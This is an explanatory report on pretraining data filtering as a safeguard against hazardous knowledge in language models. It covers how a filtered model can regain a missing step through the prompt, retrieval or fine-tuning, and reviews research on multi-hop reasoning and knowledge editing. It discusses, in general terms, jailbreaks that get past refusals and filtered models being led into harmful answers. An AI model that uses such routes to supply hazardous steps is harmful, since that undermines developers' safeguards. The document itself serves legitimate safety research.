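# Supplying a missing step to a language model whose training data was filtered

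## Knowledge chains, filtering and the ways a missing step can return

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a language model's training data before the model is first trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that some developers do this in the hope that a model never trained on harmful material will have none to repeat. A filtered model is one trained from scratch on the remaining text.

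Filtering training data offers limited protection because a dangerous project usually takes several steps, and most of them rest on ordinary science that no developer wants to delete. A filtered model therefore retains much of the related knowledge. Someone who finds the deleted step elsewhere can give it to the model and ask for help with the rest.

### How a language model holds a fact

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. It is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are called its weights. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model learns facts through these adjustments. After enough sentences about France,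 the weights make "Paris" the likely continuation of "the capital of France is". A stored fact is one that the model learned in training and can recall from its weights.

According to the survey of earlier work in *The Future of Facts* (2026), factual associations in a language model seem to sit mostly in the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, whereas the attention layers move information between positions. But that narrows the search for a particular fact only a little. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that no one can cleanly find and delete a single piece of information in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. A training set does behave like a database, and much of the appeal of filtering is that the developer can delete knowledge while it is still text.

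A model may also have seen a sentence in training without being able to use the fact it states. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that a model may reproduce a training sentence word for word and still fail to answer a plain question about its content. Here, "stored fact" means a fact the model can use on request.

The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question and anything the surrounding software adds, such as standing instructions or a document. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can use a fact that appears only in the prompt during that conversation but not in the next one. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) therefore count what the weights hold, what the prompt contains and what the system can look up as a model's knowledge. A supplied fact is one that reaches the model after pretraining,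 by any route.

### A chain with one link gone

A knowledge chain is a sequence of facts or steps in which the result depends on every one. Take an invented mantel clock, the Tarrow, which has stopped striking the hour. The repair goes like this:

1. Take off the back plate, which exposes the strike wheel.
2. Turn the strike wheel backwards by three teeth, which frees the locking pin.
3. Pull out the freed pin and fit a new one.
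4. Refit the plate, wind the clock and match the strike to the hands.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 resemble steps in the repair of many other clocks, and many ordinary pages cover them. Step 2 is peculiar to the Tarrow. Suppose a developer removes every page that mentions step 2 from the training data. Some of those pages describe the whole repair, so a little material on the other steps is lost too, but the model still learns plate removal and pin fitting from pages about other clocks. When asked how to mend a Tarrow, the filtered model can explain how to open the case and fit a new pin, but not how to free the old one. Step 2 is the missing link, the fact or step in a chain that filtering removed.

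Why not delete the neighbouring steps as well? Shumailov and colleagues answer with a toy example about animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a cat that is also big and striped; a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants a model with no notion of tigers can delete the tiger, but "big" and "striped" have to stay, because the zebra needs them. A user can then put the tiger back with one sentence in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues write the result as

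M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

where X̂ is the forbidden material, M the original model and M̂ the model without that material. In words, the model with the gap, given the right prompt, answers roughly as the complete model would have. They argue for this from examples and do not measure it, and a great deal hangs on how good the "roughly" is.

The tiger and the Tarrow are also different kinds of gap. A tiger is a combination of things the model already knows, so a user can restore it by describing the animal, and a capable model might arrive at the combination unaided. Bogen and colleagues warn that models generalise beyond their training data, so deleting text gives no guarantee about what a model can later produce. A model might infer from general knowledge of clocks that something holds the pin, but the number and direction in "three teeth, backwards" are arbitrary details of one mechanism.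 Unless the model guesses them, they have to come from somebody who has read the manual or taken a Tarrow apart. Filtering is more useful against this second kind of gap.

A test of dangerous knowledge itself contains dangerous knowledge, so researchers mostly test proxy knowledge instead. This is harmless material close to a hazardous topic.

### The shortest chain: two-hop questions

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" To answer it, a model needs to know that Kevin's favourite language is Python and that Guido van Rossum created Python. This is a two-hop question, meaning that its answer requires two facts joined through a shared item. The shared item, here Python, is called the bridge entity and appears in neither the question nor the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues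 (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, write the two facts as A → B and B → C, and the conclusion as A → C. In the Kevin example, Kevin is A, Python is B and van Rossum is C.

Many two-hop questions combine two real-world facts. One question in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) is who wrote the novel whose main character is Shere Khan. The bridge entity is *The Jungle Book* and the answer is Rudyard Kipling. Both facts may well have been in a model's pretraining data, perhaps on the same page. Kevin, however, is fictional, so no model can have learned his tastes from ordinary text. Somebody has to supply A → B, while B → C is common knowledge already in the weights.

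A filtered model is in this situation when its user has found the missing step. The owner of the Tarrow supplies "three teeth backwards frees the locking pin", the model has a stored fact about replacing locking pins, and the pin is the bridge entity between them. The full clock repair takes more than two hops, but the supplied step connects to each adjacent stored step in the same way.

A model can combine the two facts in two ways. It may answer at once, in which case it has to identify "Python" internally and get from there to van Rossum without writing anything down. Or it may first write out its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought: "Kevin's favourite language is Python; Guido van Rossum created Python; so the answer is Guido van Rossum." Each step then requires recalling only one fact, because once the model has written "Python", it is in the same position as if the user had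 asked who created Python. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) conjectures that writing the bridge entity, here Python, gives the model a clear and early representation of it, which makes the second fact easier to retrieve.

Users seldom have to ask a model for a chain of thought any more. Reasoning systems, which produce one before their final answer, became mainstream during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In studies of filtering, a model's failure to combine two facts without writing out its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what a user could get out of it.

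### Three routes back

The simplest way to return a missing step is to type it into the prompt. For example, the Tarrow's owner writes one sentence about the strike wheel and asks for the rest of the repair. This takes no technical skill, but the owner must already know the step.

Retrieval removes that requirement. Software fetches outside text, by web search or from a database, and places it in the prompt, so the owner only has to ask. Filtering a training set does not remove the deleted pages from the internet, and if a search tool can find the Tarrow manual, the model can get step 2 without anyone having known it. Search can also fail, or return a page about the wrong clock. Researchers often set that difficulty aside by comparing a closed-book test, in which the model answers from its weights alone, with an open-book test, in which the prompt includes a text that contains the answer.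 EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that co-wrote the paper of the same name, likens the open-book test to retrieval with perfect results. The test shows what a model can do with the right page, but not how often a real search would find that page.

The remaining route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This changes the weights, so the added knowledge stays from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning requires training examples, some computing power and permission to train the model.

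That permission depends on how the developer released the model. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and changed by anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several levels of release between fully closed and fully open, and treats fine-tuning through an API as a separate level, with GPT-5 as the example.

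| Route | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Open to every user; the host can screen what goes in and what comes out | Open, with no host to screen anything |
| Retrieval | Open where the host provides search or document upload, or where a user connects a search tool through the API | Open; users attach any source they like |
| Fine-tuning | Open only where the host sells it as a service | Open to anyone with the data and the hardware |

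Users can therefore supply a missing step through the prompt in nearly every deployment, but not every deployment is monitored. A host can notice when a user pastes in a suspicious paragraph, and can refuse the request, log it or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what users paste into their own copies, and can't recall the weights if it later regrets the release. Filtering matters more for open-weight models because it is one of the few protections that stay with the model after it is downloaded.

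### Absent, suppressed and refused

Three models may all fail to tell the owner about step 2 for entirely different reasons.

One model has the missing step in its weights, but its developer has trained the model to refuse when someone asks for it. This training leaves the knowledge intact, so a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal, called a jailbreak, will get the step.

In another case, the knowledge is suppressed. The developer trained the model on everything and then applied unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had acquired. Despite the name, many of the methods don't try to remove the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes "suppression-intended" techniques, which stop a model from producing certain content without claiming to erase it. They can act on the input, the model's internal state or the output.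 Circuit breaking, discussed in later sections, is post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. With any suppressed model, it is uncertain how much of the original knowledge is still in the weights and how little effort would bring it out.

The filtered model never learned step 2 in training, so the step has to come from outside the model. Clever wording will get the owner of the Tarrow at best a confident guess. EleutherAI points out that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help with something it is entirely ignorant of.

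Specialists sometimes blur this boundary because they also count retraining from scratch without the unwanted data as a form of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues report that the literature often calls such retraining the "gold standard". A filtered model meets that standard without first being trained on the data. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that if a prompt can restore knowledge even to a model that never saw it, no method of unlearning can do better, since none can remove more than all of the knowledge. Their argument holds for removal, but less clearly for suppression. Circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes a topic, and in principle that interference could affect a paragraph about strike wheels in the prompt as well as knowledge of them stored in the weights. Filtering only withholds knowledge, so it would not interfere with how the model processes the paragraph.

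Once somebody can supply the missing link, the protection that filtering still gives depends on both the model and the user. For the model, it depends on whether the model can combine a supplied step with the ones it has stored, and on how much effort it takes to restore a whole field instead of a single step. For the user, the measure that matters is marginal uplift, which is how much a model raises a user's chance of success above what the user's other resources give. An owner who has already tracked down the one odd fact about the Tarrow may also own a general manual on clock repair, in which case the model's help with the other three steps may add very little.

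## What a filtered model lacks and what it still knows

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so few public experiments compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons, under a computing contract worth $476,000. Each of their models has 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The baseline model trained on the whole text collection. For the filtered models, the researchers first removed as much proxy knowledge for biological weapons from the collection as they could find, such as facts about viruses and laboratory methods.

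None of these models is strong. O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline only until it correctly answered half the questions on a public test of this knowledge, then spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions.

### Deciding what to delete

A collection of about 410 million documents is too large for people to read, so the filter starts with a list of words. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted specialist terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had marked as proxy material. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the marked papers rather than in papers on general biology. This rule was meant to keep everyday biology vocabulary off the list, which ended up with 6,178 terms.

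A document containing two or more of these terms counts as suspect. The strong filter deletes every suspect document, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens are a closing stage of training called annealing, in which developers use a richer mix of academic and instructional text. In this stage, the weak filter applies a small classifier, a model trained to sort documents into two groups, to each suspect document and keeps those it clears. The weak filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, while the strong filter removed 9.36%.

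Both filters delete a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but more than half of what it flagged was something else. The classifier also deleted harmless text, because O'Brien and colleagues set it to remove anything with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being proxy material. The deleted documents included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled software.

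Running the classifier over the pretraining text as well kept many more documents and barely changed the scores on proxy knowledge. Much of what the strong filter deleted had therefore not contributed to the model's target knowledge. Even this fuller pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

### Closed-book scores

The main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The correct option is often the longest, probably because the question writers needed extra words to make it exactly right. Three other language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%.

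A model can therefore score well above chance on this test while knowing very little biology. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868 "robust" ones. They also ran a cloze test, which never shows the model the options together. Software attaches each answer to the question separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

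| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The filtered models score at chance on the cloze test but nine or ten points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill that still helps after the easiest questions are removed. Some may also come from real inference, since a model that knows general biology can sometimes rule out a wrong option without knowing the right one. The cloze score is the better guide to what a user would get, because a user who is missing a step doesn't normally have four candidates to show the model.

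A lower score could also mean that the filter had removed practice material and left the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice items, screened with the word list. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. They also put sixteen sample questions with answers in the prompt, which can draw out knowledge a model has but doesn't readily show. The filtered models still did worse than the baseline.

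However, the baseline also had limited knowledge of the field. Its cloze score was 11 points above chance, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open-weight model of similar size, scored 46%. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model ignorant of a field it would otherwise have learned only in part. A larger model might learn more from the proxy documents that the filter misses.

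Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, and the weak filter barely lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately, because they wanted the models to keep that knowledge. They describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor, but they explicitly claim no net loss only for subjects outside biology.

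### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Better evidence on the neighbouring sciences comes from a filtering experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, published in August 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to score every pretraining document for harmfulness and deleted those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

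On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they measure only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic's filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, or about three correct answers per hundred questions. The strong filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment removed 47% of the margin on the robust questions and all of it on the cloze test. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and questions, but Anthropic's filter clearly left more of the measured knowledge in place.

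Anthropic's researchers also wanted to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which they found suffers most when the filter deletes too much. They could control how much it deleted by adjusting the threshold. At the setting that produced the 33% figure, they saw no significant drop in chemistry, biology, prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. A stricter setting might have removed more of the hazardous knowledge, but at some point it would also have made the model worse at chemistry.

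A more capable checker didn't help. Chen and colleagues prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recognise harmful text, and it outperformed their other classifiers on documents written for the test. But when they used it to recheck what the small classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the harmful-knowledge score. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

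### Deleting words instead of documents

Document filters discard all the harmless material in a paper that has one sensitive paragraph, and they miss a sensitive sentence in a page about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, marked individual tokens for removal instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, and biology as the related field whose knowledge they wanted to preserve.

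Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. They tried two treatments for the tokens it marked. Loss masking keeps the tokens as context for the words that follow, but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

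For the same loss of medical knowledge, both kinds of token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected. Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predict medical text. With token removal, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as one trained with one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is some reassurance about larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still very small.

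These models also wrote answers to health questions that people commonly search for, a task closer to real use than either test format in *Deep Ignorance*. Another language model graded the answers. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering reduced correctness tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Either way, the answers were useless. One began by saying that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models repeated medical words from the question but almost never used them correctly.

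The filtered models still represented whether a text was medical. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and it separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the larger filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. It did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Their explanation is that a filtered model can separate the kinds of token it trained on from unfamiliar ones without having learned what the unfamiliar ones mean.

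### Filtering in released models

It is hard to know how far these results apply to the models people use. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what and how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on implementation details, which developers often leave out of model cards, the documents they publish alongside their models.

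In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had limited the hacking ability of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified these scores.

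Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be a filtered model in the sense used here. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says Moonshot removed security material during mid-training, a later stage similar to annealing, and during reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the first stage of pretraining still included security material, the model had already learned from it. Moonshot also kept general coding skills, and much of hacking is coding. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may not be able to separate.

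### What surrounds the gap

All three research projects tried to keep the neighbouring knowledge, as any developer with customers would. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on tens of thousands of general biology papers as examples of what to keep. So when a user supplies a missing step, the model is likely to know many of the facts around it. This may be why filtered models do well on open-book tests even though fine-tuning is slow to restore the missing field.

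Filtering doesn't make the model unwilling to help. O'Brien and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Putting examples in the prompt pushed this model into harmful answers more easily than it did the unfiltered version. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special facts, such as insults or a readiness to attempt whatever the user asks.

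How much a single supplied fact helps should depend on how much related knowledge the filter removed. In the clock example only one step is missing, but real filters remove more. If Rathi and Radford's model were given one medical fact, it would still lack most of the related facts, and it would probably repeat the new term without showing any understanding of it, as it did with "bone cysts". The model could connect a fact to more of what it already knows if that fact were at the edge of the deleted field, close to ordinary biology.

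Benchmarks can't show where a filtered model's knowledge ends. MMLU averages over thousands of questions, so a model can keep its score in college biology and still have lost the one harmless fact it needs for the next step in a particular chain. To find out, a researcher would have to test each step of that chain separately.

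## How a model joins a fact in the prompt to a fact in its weights

Suppose Kevin's office names its rooms after writers, and the team in the Kipling room programs in Python. Putting that one invented fact in the prompt can help the model answer three questions, each of which needs something different from its weights.

| Case | Question | Stored facts the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Who created the language used in the Kipling room? | Guido van Rossum created Python |
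| B | Which language does the team use in the room named after the author of *The Jungle Book*? | Kipling wrote *The Jungle Book* |
| C | Who created the language used in the room named after the author of *The Jungle Book*? | Both of these |

The prompt supplies the first link of the chain in case A and the last link in case B. In case C it supplies a middle link, with a stored fact on either side.

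### One pass through the layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, has 28. Attention brings information from earlier words to later ones, and the MLP layers seem to add information stored in the weights about each word. The text goes through the stack once for every token the model writes, so a model that answers immediately has to recall facts and join them in a single pass.

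Case A is the easiest for the model. As it processes "the language used in the Kipling room", attention can copy "Python" from the supplied sentence to the question. Later layers then have to recall who created Python, just as they would if the user had asked about Python by name. This fails if the model never learned who created Python. It can also fail if the prompt lists twenty rooms and attention copies the wrong language.

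In case B the question doesn't contain the word "Kipling", so the model has to recall who wrote *The Jungle Book* before it can tell which part of the prompt matters. If the recall fails, the supplied fact doesn't help. But if Python is the only language in the prompt, a model that doesn't know the author can easily pass by accident, because it can just copy the word. A list of ten rooms and ten languages would make a fairer test.

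Case C combines both difficulties. The model has to recall Kipling, find his room in the prompt, pick up "Python" and then recall van Rossum. Either recall can go wrong, and the second has fewer layers to work with because it can't start until the first has finished.

The owner's sentence about the Tarrow clock names both the strike wheel and the locking pin. The model has to recall how to reach one part and how to replace the other, and each recall starts from a word in the prompt. This makes the example different from case C, though it looks like case C because the missing step has stored steps on both sides. Someone who supplies a step in a procedure will usually name the parts involved, which makes the model's job easier than answering a riddle about the author of *The Jungle Book*.

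### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

In 2024 it was still unclear how often models joined facts internally. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* reports an early search for signs of this in Llama 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The researchers changed the description in a prompt, for example from the singer of "Thriller" to the singer of "Superstition", and checked whether the model's internal activity moved towards Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases.

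The researchers then strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did in 60% of cases. Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of the types, the evidence was strong in more than 80% of cases.

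These figures measure internal effects, not correct answers, and the models are long out of date. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but not at using it. That finding has held up better, as later work also finds that models have difficulty using the bridge entity.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model joined the facts, because the two ends of the chain may have appeared together in its training data. The same five researchers later proposed conditions for a test free of such shortcuts, and newer benchmarks include similar checks. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and rejected any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. It also counted a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it.

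With reasoning switched off, open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families joined two stored facts in 37% to 64% of cases. With four or more stored facts, they succeeded in at most 12%. Detkov and colleagues then put the facts in the prompt, replaced every name with an invented one so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models joined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time.

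The models could join facts, at least over short chains, but they were bad at recalling a fact from the weights partway through a computation. A filtered model with a supplied step should fall between the two results, since one of its links is in the prompt and the others are in its weights. Detkov and colleagues did not test that split, but they found that memory helps even when the prompt contains every fact needed. On chains of six facts, the models scored 4% to 29% with invented names and 36% to 71% with real ones.

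Joining facts in a prompt can be hard too. When Detkov and colleagues supplied a bare list of connections between 50 or 60 points, the three models could name a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Smaller models struggle with far fewer facts. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* describes a test that gives birth years for three people, links three more people to them only by a shared birth year, and asks when someone in the second group was born. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment are smaller and were trained on about half as much text. If one of them failed to join two facts without writing out its reasoning, the cause could be its size rather than the filter.

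### The bridge has to arrive in time

Zhang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on facts about invented symbols. The model learned every individual fact and some of the two-hop combinations. It could then answer new combinations if the second fact had already been the second hop of a combination in training. If that fact had appeared only by itself, the model failed, however long training continued.

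By the fifth layer, the model had correctly identified the bridge entity, but the later layers failed to look up the fact about it. When a model trains on a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up a fact from an entity identified midway through the model. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by running the text through the same layers twice, which fed the bridge entity back into the lower layers.

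Full-sized models show a similar limit. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) inserted a ready-made internal representation of the correct bridge entity into models at different layers as they processed a two-hop question. Without it, the models answered 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. Inserting it in the early to middle layers (layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised this to 20% to 26%, but inserting it at late layers failed. Naming the entity in the question gave 22% to 34%, so the earlier insertion achieved most of the gain that came from naming it.

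This timing should favour case A. The word "Python" is in the prompt from the start, so attention can bring it to the question early. In case C, the model has to work out "Kipling" before it can look for "Python", so it may find the link to van Rossum too late. A fact added by fine-tuning presents separate difficulties, although Balesni and colleagues found that a model can combine such a fact with one from pretraining.

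In longer chains, the answer can become readable in a model's internal states before the bridge entities do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, took internal states from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B partway through a question and used the same models to put those states into words. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, at about layer 5 compared with layer 10 on average in Llama 3. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at about layer 4, slightly before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model first recalls likely answers by association and selects among them later.

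If a filter has deleted the pages that describe a whole chain, the model has had less chance to associate the beginning with the end. It should then depend more on going through the chain link by link, which models do poorly when they answer immediately.

### Writing out the reasoning

A chain of thought removes most of this difficulty by splitting the question into single recalls, as it did with Kevin's favourite language. Once the model has written "Kipling", the name re-enters at the first layer, like the bridge entity in Zhang and colleagues' looped model. Every layer is then available for the next recall, so it no longer matters much at which layer the bridge appeared. The model can also match the written name to the name in the supplied sentence. Case B now needs one recall followed by an ordinary look-up, and case C needs two separate recalls.

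Writing out the steps doesn't supply a fact that the model lacks. If the filter also removed the authorship of *The Jungle Book*, the model may write down the wrong author and reason correctly from that name to the wrong room. The model also has to notice that the supplied fact is relevant. This is easy when a user types the fact next to the question, but harder when a search tool returns it in the middle of a long page.

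### A rough rule for accuracy

If each step is a separate recall, the chance of a correct result is roughly the product of the chances at each step:

accuracy ≈ r₁ × r₂ × … × u

Each r is the chance that the model correctly recalls a stored fact, and u is the chance that it uses the supplied fact correctly. If u is 95% and the model recalls each stored fact 90% of the time, it gets case A or case B right in about 86% of attempts and case C right in about 77% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). Mending the Tarrow takes three stored steps.

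| Stored facts needed | Recall of each is 90% | Recall of each is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One (case A or B) | 86% | 57% |
| Two (case C) | 77% | 34% |
| Three (the Tarrow repair) | 69% | 21% |

Weak recall does more damage when a chain of reasoning needs more stored facts. A filter that also removes some neighbouring knowledge can therefore work quite well at keeping a model from completing a long chain, even after someone has supplied the missing step. An open-book test wouldn't reveal this, because the supplied text contains the answer and the model hardly needs its stored facts.

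The rule treats the recalls as independent, which they aren't. A model that knows how to open a clock probably also knows how to fit a pin, so on questions with one definite answer it will get the whole chain right a little more often than the rule predicts.

The rule greatly overestimates accuracy when the model answers without written reasoning. Liu and colleagues' data include 1,029 two-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B could correctly state each fact separately. Every r is close to 100%, so the rule predicts nearly perfect accuracy, but the model answered only 609 of the questions correctly, or 59%. GPT-J-6B, an older model, answered 44% correctly. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B scored 41% and GPT-J-6B scored 19%. For immediate answers, the rule therefore needs another factor for joining the facts. This factor was about 0.6 for Llama 3 8B when both facts were stored in its weights,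 and it would probably be higher if one of them were in the prompt.

### Experiments with a new fact in the prompt

Research on knowledge editing offers the most direct tests of a chain of facts split between the prompt and the weights. Knowledge editing usually aims to correct a single fact in a model, for example after a footballer changes clubs. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on the corrected fact. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, covers several methods that edit the weights and one that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

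Two of the tests in RippleEdits match cases A and B. Suppose the prompt names a new sibling for the musician Prince. A question about the profession of Prince's sibling is case A, because the prompt names the sibling and the model has to recall the profession. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records is case B, because the model has to recall that Prince founded the label and then find his sibling in the prompt. RippleEdits has no equivalent of case C because its questions involve at most two hops.

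Cohen and colleagues first checked that the model could repeat the new fact and already had the stored knowledge behind each question. They also limited answers to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. Since recall was already assured, the scores are a fair estimate of u for immediate answers. These are the results for the largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters:

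| New fact in the prompt | Case A (% correct) | Case B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| True and recent | 100 | 91.3 |
| False, about a subject chosen at random | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| False, about a well-known subject | 86.1 | 65.6 |

The tests with recent facts most closely resemble giving a filtered model a missing step. These facts entered Wikidata after July 2022, and Cohen and colleagues intended them to be new to the models. GPT-3 used them almost without error. The original LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, did less well, scoring 74.8% in case A. This was still better than the 47.8% it scored after ROME, a method that edits the weights, had inserted the same kind of fact.

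The scores for case B need some caution because the answer is in the prompt and a model may copy it. MQuAKE, another editing benchmark, has a similar weakness. In the set that Shi used with Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases ended in the new fact. A high average on such a set doesn't show that a model can reason from the new fact, as a filtered model must in case A.

Newer models did surprisingly badly on a different kind of test. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a statement about cause and effect, followed by a yes-or-no question. In one example, the statement is that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, and the question is whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. Both models surely know that vegetables are healthy. Yet when the statement added new information like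 this, they answered only 60% to 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o stayed in that range even when instructed to think step by step, and GPT-5 was running in its reasoning mode.

The odd example may explain why this result seems to contradict the claim that written reasoning solves the problem. A model could answer "no" because it doubts that rain makes children eat vegetables. Yamin and colleagues similarly suggest that the models have a weak prior belief against the premise. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score to about 90%. So little training more likely taught the model to take the premise at face value than to join facts in a new way. A clock owner who quotes a repair step makes a much more believable claim, so the low scores are probably a poor guide to how well a model would use that step.

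### When the prompt contradicts the weights

The model's task is harder when the prompt contradicts a fact in its weights. Yamin and colleagues give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer correctly with "Italy," the model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but keep the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

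GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on questions whose premise agreed with what they had learned, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the premise contradicted it. In those cases, their responses switched between the stored fact and the supplied one. Telling a model to trust the prompt may not prevent this. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) reports that models still fell back on stored knowledge in multi-hop questions when told to use only the text provided.

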